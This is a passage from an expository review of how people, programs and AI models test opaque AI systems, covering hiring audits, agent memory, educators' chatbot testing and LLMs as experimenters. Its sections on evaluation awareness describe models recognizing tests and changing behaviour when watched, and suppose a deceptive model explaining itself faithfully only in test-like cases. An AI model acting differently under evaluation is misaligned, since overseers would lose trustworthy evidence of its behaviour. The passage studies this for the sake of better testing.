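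Real models do show interactions of this kind. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) gave five OpenAI models 164 programming problems. The prompts used three output formats, three roles for the model and three levels of urgency, in all 27 combinations. For each combination, the researchers added up the separate effects to predict the result, then compared the prediction with the actual result.

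In the GPT-4o family, combinations of all three elements reduced the share of correct solutions by 3 to 12 percentage points more than predicted. The largest shortfall, 12.2 points or 20 of the 164 problems, occurred when GPT-4o-mini had to answer in JSON, play an expert and respond to a moderately urgent request. The newer GPT-4.1 models resisted the effect. Because the study tested eight such combinations on each of five models, the largest shortfall is probably partly due to chance. Still, the study shows that interactions found in one family of models may be absent from the next.

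Context can also determine whether a candidate's name affects a hiring decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details to the prompt such as company names and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent between racial and gender groups, even though earlier studies suggested that simple instructions against bias could prevent such differences. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their result may not hold for a hiring agent given several pages of context.

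Testing every pair of ten features, along with the baseline and the single changes, would take about 11,000 runs at 200 per condition. *TCARD* (2026) uses a sequence that needs fewer runs to study 15 optional instructions in a prompt. It first tests each instruction alone on 50 problems, then runs 21 planned combinations of at most three instructions. This can't separate every possible interaction, but it includes combinations that VOTAT leaves out.

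### Memory and resets

For a language model by itself, starting a new conversation is close to a full reset, because using a model normally doesn't change its parameters. An agent also has tools, files and sometimes notes from earlier sessions, which a new conversation may not reset. If the refund agent approves a request, the shop's records will show that the customer already has the money. A tester who sends the same request again is then testing a different situation, in which a refusal would be correct.

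Stored information can affect apparently unrelated decisions. The cues that Tonneau and colleagues used included a line of memory giving the user's name and an earlier conversation, such as one about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power. Both shifted the models' answers to questions about health, salaries and the law.

The documents an agent retrieves are also inputs, although the user may never see them. Usman (2026) tested their influence in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* by giving agents two mirrored sets of five documents and comparing their decisions. The difference between those decisions helped predict which combinations of model and task other sets of 45 documents would affect most. The experiment covered only one invented setting, about remote work, but it shows that a tester can vary what an agent reads as well as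 what a user asks.

Memory also matters within a single task, because each step's result becomes an input to the next. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes an expense reimbursement task on which the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. It attributes the gap to runs diverging early and the differences then compounding, especially in tasks that involve several applications. To find out what a change did, a tester should therefore look for the first step where the runs differ, as well as compare the final results.

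A true reset of the refund agent would require the tester to:

- start a new conversation and restore the agent's stored memory to its original contents,
- restore the order records and any files the agent can change,
- keep the same documents available for retrieval,
- use the same version of the model, its instructions and its tools.

The shop could do all of this on a separate copy of the system. A customer can do little more than start a new conversation, and may not know what the agent has stored. As with any device whose memory has no known limit, clean trials can't prove that nothing remains from earlier ones. A company may also update the model between trials. The best protection against this is to mix baseline and altered requests in random order, so that a mid-test update affects both about equally.

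### Tests that the agent recognizes

Unlike an air conditioner, an AI model may recognize that it is being tested, and this evaluation awareness can change its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers altered models' internal signals to make them more or less aware of being tested. This changed the models' safety-related behavior, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. One model might behave better because it is being watched, while another might take more risks because it assumes that nothing in a simulation is real.

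*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognize tests. The researchers showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and asked several questions about whether each was a test. They scored the answers by the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

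These figures show what models can recognize when asked, but not how often they consider the possibility during a task, which is harder to measure because a model may never mention it. The choice of real conversations also affected the results. All the models considered conversations written by Claude models more natural than those written by others, so using mostly Claude conversations would change the ranking.

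Recognition limits what a tester can infer from a good result. Let $r$ be the share of tests that an agent recognizes, $f_1$ its failure rate when it recognizes a test and $f_0$ its failure rate otherwise. The tester observes

$$f = r f_1 + (1 - r) f_0$$

If an agent never fails when it recognizes a test but fails 5 percent of the time otherwise, and it recognizes 80 percent of tests, the observed failure rate is 1 percent. If it recognizes every test, the observed rate is zero, however often it fails in ordinary use. More tests of the same kind don't correct this, because the bound of $3/n$ after $n$ runs without a failure applies only to similar tests.

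A controlled comparison doesn't solve this problem, because both versions of the request may look like a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that differed only in the name, the models declared a tie every time. When asked what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89 percent of cases. However, the models also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. The ties therefore don't show that the models were hiding a preference, since otherwise identical applications are a good reason to declare a tie.

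Vohra and Ravikiran disguised their audits by mixing applications of different quality and balancing the names across the whole set, so that no single request looked like an audit. The models then described only 2 percent of requests as fairness tests. When they had to choose from a list of possible purposes, however, they chose fairness testing for 70 percent of the disguised audits and 74 percent of requests that contained no racial comparison. The list had apparently suggested the answer, so the way a tester measures awareness can make models seem more aware than they are.

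### Asking the agent to explain itself

Unlike a microworld, an AI agent can answer questions about its own behavior. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should use this ability by having models teach them, with explanations adapted to what the user already understands. A good explanation could save a tester hundreds of runs by suggesting which feature to change. But a convincing explanation can have little to do with what determined the model's response.

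One way to check an explanation is to use it to predict what the model will do when the input changes. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Eighteen models made yes-or-no decisions, for example about whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Five other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure of success was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

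$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, the gain is a third, because it removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error.

The gain was between 11 and 37 percent, so explanations from every model contained some useful information. A model's explanation of its own decision also helped more than an explanation from another model that had reached the same decision. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

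However, between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although anyone relying on its explanation would have predicted that it would continue.

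A model's explanation can also leave out a feature that affected its decision. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate for loan applications was 3.7 percentage points higher when the application mentioned a minority religion. The model cited religion as a reason in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the mention changed its decision.

A tester can use the same method on the refund agent. Suppose it refuses a large request in a second language and gives the high amount as the reason. If the amount is the only reason, the agent should also refuse most requests for the same amount in the first language. It approves 88 percent of them, so the explanation is wrong or incomplete. The tester should ask for explanations in a copy of the session, since the question and answer would otherwise become part of the context for later decisions.

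Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *Would this change your answer?* in which the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called "randomNum", giving the wrong range for its results in 26 of 30 runs. One possible explanation was that the names of the function's parameters, "max" and "min", had misled the model. The researchers' program renamed them "a" and "b" without altering the calculation, and the error occurred in only one of 30 runs. The researchers still don't treat such explanations as established, because the explanations may leave out other important causes.

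Prediction tests are less reassuring when a model is trying to deceive. Kim and colleagues concede that their approach may not suit such models, although they suggest that a long conversation would make it harder for a deceptive model to stay consistent. Such a model could also accurately describe its behavior in every case that looks like a test and leave out the rest.

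## Observation of people testing AI systems

The hiring audits used thousands of planned requests, but people who build or use an AI system for their own work usually try far fewer. Studies that recorded some of these people show which probes they choose when nobody has designed the test for them, and what they come to believe about the system.

### Educators who tested their own chatbots

In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 87 college and university educators who took an online course about AI. The course taught them to write instructions for a chatbot and evaluate its answers, then asked them to build a chatbot for their own work, test it and release it if they wished. They built 214 chatbots and released 36. The platform, Playlab, stored every conversation, so the researchers could compare what builders had tried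 with what users tried later. The record contains 713 conversations by builders and 902 by the students, instructors and staff who used the released chatbots.

The researchers had a language model sort the builders' testing into four modes. Its labels agreed closely with a human coder's in a sample.

| Testing mode | What the builder did | Chatbots | Educators, by their most rigorous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
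| Iterative refinement | Tested repeatedly and revised the chatbot after seeing the results | 14% | 23% |
| Limited evaluation | Ran a few tests, usually of the main function or one worrying behavior | 29% | 38% |
| Opportunistic exploration | Chatted casually or inconsistently | 39% | 23% |
| No testing | Left little or no sign of testing | 19% | 16% |

In one limited evaluation, a builder posed as a student and asked when classes began. Another builder explored a physics tutor opportunistically, typing "teach me something." The median educator held three test conversations, while the five most active held half of the total. For 61 percent of the tested chatbots, all testing took place on a single day before release.

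Some of the untested chatbots may be abandoned exercises, since 27 of the 214 still had the platform's unedited template as their instructions. The first row of the table is also uncertain, because Playlab keeps no history of edits to a chatbot's instructions and the researchers had to infer refinement from the conversations. In one example, the builder of a course policy assistant asked whether two learning objectives were really less important, and in a later conversation asked whether any objectives were more important than others. The builder may have edited the instructions in between, but the question changed too, so a better answer would not show that the edit had worked.

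### How much misuse the builders had tried

To see whether the builders had tested the right things, Xiao and colleagues labeled users' messages as desired or adversarial. Adversarial messages included requests for the answer to an exercise, requests to write an assignment, attempts to get around the chatbot's rules, and questions about how to avoid detection. The researchers counted each pair of chatbot and kind of use once, so 20 students asking a math tutor for answers would count as one pair. A pair counted as tested if the builder had tried that kind of use on that chatbot at least once.

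Users made adversarial requests to 14 of the 36 released chatbots, which produced 23 pairs. Builders had already tried six of these, leaving 17, or 74 percent of adversarial use, untested. By the same count, builders had tried 91 percent of the routine uses.

The 74 percent is therefore a share of kinds of misuse on a few chatbots, not of messages. With only 23 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 54 to 87 percent, and it would be wider if pairs from the same chatbot tend to resemble each other. The counting rule also favors the builders, because one attempt is weak evidence when a chatbot's answers vary. Even a builder who asks three times and is refused each time can only rule out failure rates above 63 percent.

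The untested cases included serious failures. Giving away answers accounted for 38 percent of the failures in users' conversations, but only 4 percent of those in builders' conversations. In 92 percent of these cases, the chatbot's instructions already prohibited direct answers. Users asked eight of the chatbots for answers, but builders had earlier tried this with only two of them.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that this omission occurs because educators naturally play the cooperative student they have in mind when they teach, rather than the student who wants a shortcut. Positive testing doesn't explain the omission, because asking for an answer and expecting a refusal would itself have been a positive test of the rule.

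Chatbots that were tested more did not fail less often after release. Across the 36 chatbots, the correlation between the number of test conversations and the failure rate was 0.05. With so few chatbots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about -0.3 to 0.4. Builders also have reason to test more when a chatbot misbehaves, which could hide a benefit of testing. The researchers counted a response as a failure if it departed from the chatbot's own instructions, so a careful builder who wrote more rules gave the chatbot more rules to break. The researchers think builders tested the wrong situations, which would fit these results, but the study had no comparison group of builders who tested the right ones.

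### Generalizing from one success

Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, found that people without AI expertise try out prompts opportunistically and generalize from single successes. They also tend to assume that instructions that work for a person will work for a chatbot.

Later studies mostly support this. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024), a controlled study of 120 beginning programmers at three institutions, found that they had trouble both writing prompts and editing them when the resulting code was wrong. Editing is the step most like a controlled test, since the programming problem stays the same and only the prompt changes. The educators in the chatbot study had lessons in evaluating AI answers and were building something they might use in their own work, yet few tested and revised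 repeatedly. Nobody measured how they tested before the course, so the lessons may still have helped.

The builders in the chatbot study covered 91 percent of routine use, so they did not simply test badly. They were good at anticipating people who would use the chatbot as intended, but much worse at anticipating everyone else.

### Learning about an agent from its results

People can run fewer trials with an agent than with a chatbot in the same time, because an agent may work for several minutes on one prompt while a chatbot answers within seconds. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had used an agent. In an hour-long session, each participant thought aloud while working on two tasks, such as planning a three-day holiday or making slides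 for a ten-minute talk.

Many participants did not know what the agent could do or how much detail it needed. They worried that a poor prompt would set off a lot of unnecessary work, which the researchers call "prompt gambling." Some participants entered only the first step of the task and planned to add the others later, but the agent treated that step as the whole task. Others wrote a very detailed prompt to prevent mistakes.

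Participants then based their understanding of the agent on its output. One participant thought they would need to supply material for the slides and was surprised when the agent did the research itself. Revising a belief after such a result is reasonable, but participants' new beliefs remained incomplete and specific to the task they were doing.

On a 100-point usability scale, participants rated Manus about 21 points higher than Operator for making slides but about 11 points lower for planning a holiday. Each average comes from only 10 to 13 people, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain. Still, someone who had tried both agents only on slides could easily have picked the less suitable one for planning a holiday.

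Failures were even harder to interpret. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one technical error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator often froze without an error message. Participants blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves, and some did not notice that anything had gone wrong. In a microworld, by contrast, every trial ends with a clear reading of every output.

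When a result was poor, several participants thought starting over would be quicker than asking the agent for changes. Starting over may well be the best way to get decent slides, but it is uninformative as a test because a new prompt and a new run change everything at once.

Shome and colleagues chose simple tasks that they knew the agents could do, so harder tasks would probably cause more confusion. OpenAI has since built Operator into another product, and newer agents may report their errors better. The participants also had a job to finish and were not asked to learn how the agent worked. Microworld experiments suggest that having a specific goal is enough to hinder learning.

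### Chess players who tested their partner

Some people deliberately probe an AI system in the middle of a task. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 members of a chess club play as a team with an AI. On each turn, the player chose to be either the "brain", which names a type of piece, such as a knight, or the "hand", which chooses a move with a piece of that type. The AI took the other role. It was a chess engine that imitates human play, including mistakes, at the level of an intermediate club player. The players did not know how strong it was.

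In interviews after the game, some players said they had used turns with an obvious move to test how good the AI was. One had an undefended piece under attack and chose to be the hand, to see whether the AI would name that type of piece.

This is a well-chosen test because the player already knows the right answer and can judge the response immediately. But the player learns much more from a failure than from a pass. Suppose a strong partner would pass 99 percent of the time and a weak one 80 percent, and the player considers the two equally likely. After a pass, the chance that the partner is strong rises only from 50 to 55 percent. After a failure, it falls to about 5 percent. To tell a good partner from an excellent one, the player would need a harder position, but the right answer would also be harder to know.

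Other players changed their minds because of moves that nobody had planned as a test. One began to restrict the AI's choices after an early move lost a knight. Another thought the AI was playing "worse and worse" and became convinced it was doing so on purpose. The engine's strength never changed, but an engine that imitates human mistakes will sometimes make several close together. The player apparently mistook chance variation for a change in the system.

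Other players grew more confident in the same engine as the game went on. They may have been right, since the players ranged from novices to advanced club members and could reasonably judge the same partner differently. The result may also have affected their views. Players who won felt more cohesion with the AI than those who lost or drew. They also reported more trust, although that difference could be due to chance.

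Nargund and colleagues do not report how many players made deliberate probes or whether those players judged the AI more accurately. Their questionnaires covered trust, cohesion, satisfaction and agreement with the AI's moves. The researchers could also have asked players to estimate the engine's rating and compared the estimates with the true one.

### A word game in which researchers could check beliefs

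Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, compared people's beliefs about an AI with the truth. In their game, an AI called WordBot gave one-word hints and a person guessed the target word.

The researchers first had to work out how WordBot behaved, because they couldn't reliably predict this from its design. WordBot had access to a knowledge base that linked Paris to France and the Eiffel Tower, but its hints for "Paris" were "city," "usa" and "plant." The researchers analyzed actual games and found that WordBot doesn't remember earlier rounds and rarely adjusts its hints in response to wrong guesses. About 29 percent of its hints are synonyms and 11 percent are antonyms. Its hints are bad 35 percent of the time for places and 11 percent for food.

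In a first study, 11 people thought aloud while they played. The most common kind of remark, 18 of the 100 that the researchers coded, expressed confusion or distrust at something unexpected. Some players looked for a clever reason behind plainly unhelpful hints. Others quickly blamed the AI and were slow to consider that they had misread a hint. For example, one player was confused to get both "chill" and "hectic," which make more sense together if you know that WordBot also uses antonyms. Players often changed their beliefs when the game revealed the target word, because they couldn't see what a hint had meant until then.

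In a second study, 89 people played five or ten rounds online as guessers and then rated statements about WordBot. The table compares those who won at least the median number of rounds with the rest. A higher number means stronger agreement.

| Statement about WordBot | Winners | Others | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts its hints to guesses | 3.9 | 4.6 | Rarely |
| Remembers earlier rounds | 3.6 | 4.4 | Never |
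| Gives many antonyms | 3.5 | 4.6 | 11% of hints |
| Gives many synonyms | 5.0 | 5.1 | 29% of hints |
| Knows about pop culture | 3.7 | 4.3 | No |
| Knows about places | 4.2 | 4.8 | Somewhat |
| Knows about food | 4.4 | 4.8 | Fairly well |

Only the first three differences are statistically significant. Gero and colleagues conclude that people who won more often had more accurate beliefs, while the others overestimated the AI.

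But the less successful players agreed more with all seven statements, including the fairly accurate one about food. A general tendency to agree, or a high opinion of AI in general, could produce this pattern even if all the players had learned the same things about WordBot.

It is also unclear whether accurate beliefs helped people win. They might have, since a player who knows that WordBot ignores wrong guesses won't search the next hint for a reaction to their last guess. Winning could equally have helped people understand the hints, or more attentive players could have been better at both winning and understanding the hints.

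The beliefs of people who played ten rounds were no more accurate than those of people who played five, possibly because the game gave them little chance to run a controlled test. To find out whether hints depend on guesses, a player would have to play the same word twice with different guesses, but each round brought a new word.

### Tools that help people test

Several tools are meant to compensate for these weaknesses, and Xiao and colleagues mention three. One shows responses to different prompts side by side, which makes it easier to change one thing and see the effect. Another scores responses against criteria the user has chosen, which gives people firmer evidence than a general impression. The third lets teachers try out a tutor on simulated students, so builders can see how it handles users unlike themselves.

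*Botender* (2025) describes a tool for online communities that design an AI agent together. It generates example cases meant to expose problems in the agent's prompt. The validation study used nine prompts, three for each of three mistakes that people without AI expertise often make. For every prompt, the researchers generated five cases with Botender's method and five with a simpler method, and each participant reviewed the cases for one prompt. This design could show whether the cases reveal the mistakes, but not whether people who use the tool later learn to think of such cases themselves.

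Xiao and colleagues recommend two habits that need no special software:

- The builder holds one test conversation for each kind of misuse that earlier users have attempted.
- After each edit, the builder sends the message that failed before and records both responses along with the edit.

The second habit applies VOTAT (varying one thing at a time) to a chatbot by keeping the message fixed and changing only the instructions. The builder would still have to send the message several times before and after the edit, since the response may vary by chance. The first habit protects only against misuse that somebody has already seen, and the researchers' list comes from 14 chatbots. The researchers have not yet tested whether either habit reduces failures.

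### Comparison with microworlds

Casual chatting with a chatbot resembles how some people start in a microworld, by changing every variable at once, because each new message differs from the last in topic, wording and length. However, the shares of systematic testers are not comparable, because "iterative refinement" in the chatbot study only means testing and revising repeatedly, whether or not the builder held anything constant. The share of chatbots that had a properly controlled test may therefore be even lower than 14 percent.

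Familiarity may be part of the problem in both settings. Familiar names led students in Beckmann and Goode's cherry tree experiment to assume more links in advance. A chatbot that uses ordinary language invites even more assumptions, because people have been having conversations all their lives. This is only an analogy so far, since none of these studies compared a familiar-seeming AI system with an unfamiliar one that behaved identically.

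Judging educators by the standards of a microworld would also be unfair, because MicroDYN sets aside time for exploration, while an educator mainly wants a chatbot that is good enough for a class. Three short conversations may be a sensible amount of testing for a chatbot that suggests discussion topics, but they are a poor basis for trusting a rule that students have good reason to break.

The greatest difference from microworld studies is in what researchers can measure. They know a microworld's equations, but nobody has such equations for Operator or most chatbots. The chatbot study therefore measured which situations builders had tried, not what they understood, and the study of agents relied on what participants said. Gero and colleagues could score beliefs only because they had analyzed one fairly simple AI by hand, and they covered only seven statements.

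Studies also differ in how they find out what people believe. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a research workshop, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) list interviews, thinking aloud, comprehension scales, prediction tests and drawings. They warn that each method rests on different assumptions about what a belief about a system is, which makes results hard to compare.

Prediction tests seem the most useful when the true structure is unknown. The researcher asks a person what the agent will do in a new situation and then runs the agent to see. Sanchez and colleagues describe a belief worth checking this way. Programmers often keep a list of files that their version-control software should ignore, and some may assume that a coding agent can't read those files. If they are wrong, the agent could send passwords or other sensitive data to an outside company. A programmer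 can test the assumption safely by putting a made-up phrase in one of the listed files and asking the agent to find it.

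## Programs and AI models as testers of opaque systems

Software can run thousands of tests and record every result, so it could do much of the testing that people skip. A conventional program needs a precise description of what the system might be like. An AI model can start with much less information, but it may choose poor tests or misread the results.

### A program that questions a planning agent

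A planning agent is a program that works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) presents a method for learning what each of an agent's actions requires and changes. In one example, a delivery agent has the action "load truck," which it can use only if the truck and the package are at the same place. Afterward, the package is in the truck and no longer at that place. The program that assesses the agent is given the action's name and a list of facts it can check, such as where the package is, but not which facts matter.

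Before an action, a fact may have to be true, have to be false, or be irrelevant. The action may then make it true, make it false or leave it alone. That makes nine combinations, of which the method excludes two: making something true that already had to be true, and making something false that already had to be false. With $p$ facts and $a$ actions, the number of possible models is therefore

$$7^{pa}$$

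Two actions and five facts already allow 282 million models. The program narrows them down as follows:

1. It begins with an empty model, which contains no requirements or effects.
2. It picks one open detail, such as whether loading requires the package to be next to the truck, and makes three versions of each remaining model, one for each possible answer.
3. It takes two versions and searches for a starting situation and a plan for which they predict different outcomes.
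4. The agent carries out the plan in a simulator, and the program records how many steps the agent completed and the situation at the end.
5. The program discards any version that the result contradicts, along with every more detailed model that builds on it. One rejection removes three models at the next level of detail and nine at the level after that.
6. It repeats this until it has settled every detail.

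Suppose loading puts the package in the truck in one version and changes nothing in another. The program places the truck and the package together and has the agent load once. The package ends up in the truck, which eliminates the second version.

Sometimes the agent can't carry out the plan. If the program has not yet considered the package's location, for example, it may set up a situation in which the package is somewhere else. The failure doesn't show which version is wrong, so the program looks for a situation in which the action works and then checks the additional facts one at a time, much like a person using VOTAT (varying one thing at a time).

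Verma and colleagues tried the method on agents with hidden models from a planning competition. Four of the ten problems show how the work grows:

| Problem | Facts | Actions | Details to settle | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 1,476 | 370 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 |

Logistics has about $10^{91}$ possible models, so identifying one of them could take about 303 yes-or-no questions. The program needed only 68 queries because each result shows the whole final situation.

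Verma and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends with a model that behaves exactly like the agent's. This is consistent with Moore's proof that no finite experiment can distinguish a machine from all possible others, because the method limits the alternatives in advance. It assumes that the user's list of facts is enough to describe the agent's actions, that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and that the program can observe the whole situation. If the agent can't load fragile packages and the list doesn't include whether a package is fragile, the same query may succeed one time and fail another, and none of the program's candidate models will fit.

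The simulator is an equally strong assumption, because it has to start from any situation the program chooses, which is much more demanding than resetting it to a fixed starting point. The findings hold outside the simulator only as far as it matches the real world.

*User-Aligned Autonomous Capability Assessment of Black-Box AI Systems* (Verma and Srivastava, 2024) describes later versions that relax some of these conditions. One updates an old model of an agent that has since changed, which takes less work than a full new assessment. Another handles actions with uncertain results. A third describes what the agent can achieve by combining actions. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) reports tests of this third version on simple agents in grid-based video games.

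In a user study of this third version, one group of 54 people read descriptions of the agent's combined capabilities and another 54 read descriptions of its basic actions. The first group answered questions about the agent's plans faster and more accurately. Neither group tested the agent, so the study can't show whether reading a program's description is better than testing the agent oneself.

The original method also covers less than most users need to know. The program gives the agent a plan and learns what happens when the agent carries it out, but it doesn't learn which plan the agent would choose. Users of an agent that decides on refunds need to know what it would choose. Such an agent also reads free text, and nobody can list in advance every fact about a message that might affect its decision.

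### Adults and language models with the same machine

Language models can read a description of a system and propose tests in ordinary words, so they don't need such a list. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) compared six models with 102 adults on a simulated machine with four objects. Some of the objects, called "nexioms," could switch the machine on. Under one rule any nexiom was enough, and under the other all of them had to be on the machine together. Participants tested whatever combinations they liked and stopped when they were ready. They then had to identify every nexiom and choose the right rule.

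Four objects and two rules give 32 possible explanations. Each test has only two outcomes, so no strategy can guarantee an answer in fewer than five tests. The table shows how often each group got both the objects and the rule right.

| | One nexiom is enough | Nexioms must combine | Average tests when successful, nexioms combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 10.4 |
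| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 12.0 |

When the nexioms had to combine, GPT-5 succeeded in 92 percent of trials and adults in 67 percent. Samiei and colleagues emphasize that even strong models generally remained below the top human performers, but they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5's 24 trials were four repetitions of six setups, which makes its lead over the average adult less certain.

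Both people and models ran more tests when nexioms had to be combined to switch the machine on, since testing single objects then never worked. Adults typically began by testing one object at a time and gradually moved to pairs. The most successful adults moved to well-chosen combinations much sooner. GPT-5 made a partly similar shift, adjusting the number of objects it tested together as it eliminated explanations.

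In the same experiment, one group watched somebody else's tests, and another proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's instead. When the nexioms had to combine, 69 percent of the people who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45 percent of those who watched and 12 percent of those who proposed tests without seeing their results. A user who only reads an automated tester's log is in much the same position as the people who watched. However, watching was as effective as acting in one of the microworld experiments, and a good tester can give the user a conclusion as well as a log.

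### Correct predictions from a wrong diagram

An AI tester can also predict a system's behavior correctly without understanding the system. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put AI agents in a simulated laboratory where hidden equations determined how a crystal's properties, such as its temperature, affected one another and its resonance frequency. An agent saw some earlier measurements, changed the settings of one crystal, and then predicted the frequency of another that followed the same equations. It also had to submit a causal diagram.

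The agents ran on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, and Qwen3.5 with and without step-by-step reasoning. Yang and colleagues scored the diagrams with a measure called $F_1$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the agent's arrows that are real and $R$ is the share of real arrows that the agent drew. An agent that draws half of the real arrows and no false ones scores 0.67.

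In systems with six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted better when it only had measurements to look at, but drew much better diagrams when it could also experiment:

| What GPT-5.2 had to work with | Correct predictions | Diagram score |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Measurements and its own interventions | 80% | 0.80 |

Predicting the frequency requires only its equation, so an agent can do it correctly while misunderstanding how the other properties affect one another. People in microworlds can likewise reach a target without being able to draw the causal diagram. But when somebody changes a property that affects the frequency through other properties, an agent with the wrong diagram won't foresee the indirect effects.

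When GPT-5-mini received a well-designed series of interventions instead of choosing its own, its prediction accuracy on four-variable systems rose from 48 to 90 percent, but its diagrams of their structure got worse. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Yang et al., 2025) mentions a similar finding from a task in which a model could query a black box, test a hypothesis or stop at each turn. Receiving another agent's data was not equivalent to designing the queries.

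Many failures came from stopping too soon. Successful and failed runs both left about half of the permitted interventions unused, but the failed runs tended to end with equations that contradicted the agent's own data. Accuracy on four-variable systems rose from 48 to 60 percent with an added step in which the agent compared its equations with the data before answering. That is only six more correct answers out of 50, so chance may explain part of the gain. The check is simple arithmetic that a conventional program could do every time.

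The strongest model, GPT-5.2, also did worse as systems grew. With seven variables, 64 percent of its predictions were correct, and its diagrams had almost five missing, extra or reversed arrows on average.

### Repeated guesses

*Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at how models revise their guesses. A model had to discover a hidden formula, such as A + B/C, by choosing values for the variables and reading the result. The 174 formulas had three to five variables each. The study tested seven models, all old by 2026: Llama 3.1 8B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o.

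Without examples or guidance, the models found between 0.6 and 16.1 percent of the formulas, and GPT-4o did best. Only 22 percent of their trials changed a single variable. The others changed several or repeated an earlier trial.

The models also often repeated their guesses. In a sample of runs that Knežević and colleagues labeled by hand, the rate of repeated hypotheses reached 44 percent for Qwen2.5 32B, compared with 19 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. The Qwen models also tended to adjust the numbers in an old guess instead of reconsidering its form. For example, a model that had guessed A + B might change it to 2A + B without considering whether the formula divides by B.

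Knežević and colleagues suggest that this may be confirmation bias, in which the model treats new evidence as support for its earlier guess. That is plausible, but a model that is bad at finding formulas would also return to the few it can generate. The sample was also small, and the 44 percent figure has a standard error of 13 percentage points.

Guidance modeled on science teaching changed the exploration dramatically. With instructions to change one variable at a time and to analyze each result, 92 percent of trials changed a single variable, but success rose much less:

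| Model, without examples | No guidance | Verifier only | Full guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6.3% | 8.6% | 20.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.6% | 13.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 19.5% | 19.5% |

The full guidance included a verifier that told the model whether its formula was correct. GPT-4o did equally well with the verifier alone and with the full guidance, but for the other two models, most of the gain came from the rest of the guidance.

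In another condition, the models received data in which one variable had already been changed at a time, and the best model still found only 16.7 percent of the formulas. Like many of the Hungarian pupils, the models had useful evidence but usually could not work out the answer from it. The formulas also multiply and divide variables, so the effect of one variable usually depends on another, and changes from a single baseline may not be enough to identify the formula.

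Knežević and colleagues deliberately gave the models no tools. A model allowed to write code could list the possible formulas with three variables and discard those that don't fit, which is essentially how Verma and colleagues' program works. The results show how these models reason by themselves, and an AI agent with a programming tool could probably do better.

### Results that date quickly

In January 2025, *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) already found large differences between models when it tested four of them on the game Little Alchemy 2. Players combine elements such as water and fire to create new ones, and only about 1.3 percent of the possible combinations work. In 500 attempts, Llama 3.1 8B discovered 9 elements, Llama 3.1 70B discovered 25 and GPT-4o discovered 35, while human players averaged 42. o1, an early reasoning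 model, discovered 177, so the paper's title does not fit it. The game also rewards knowledge of what things are made of, so it measures more than exploration.

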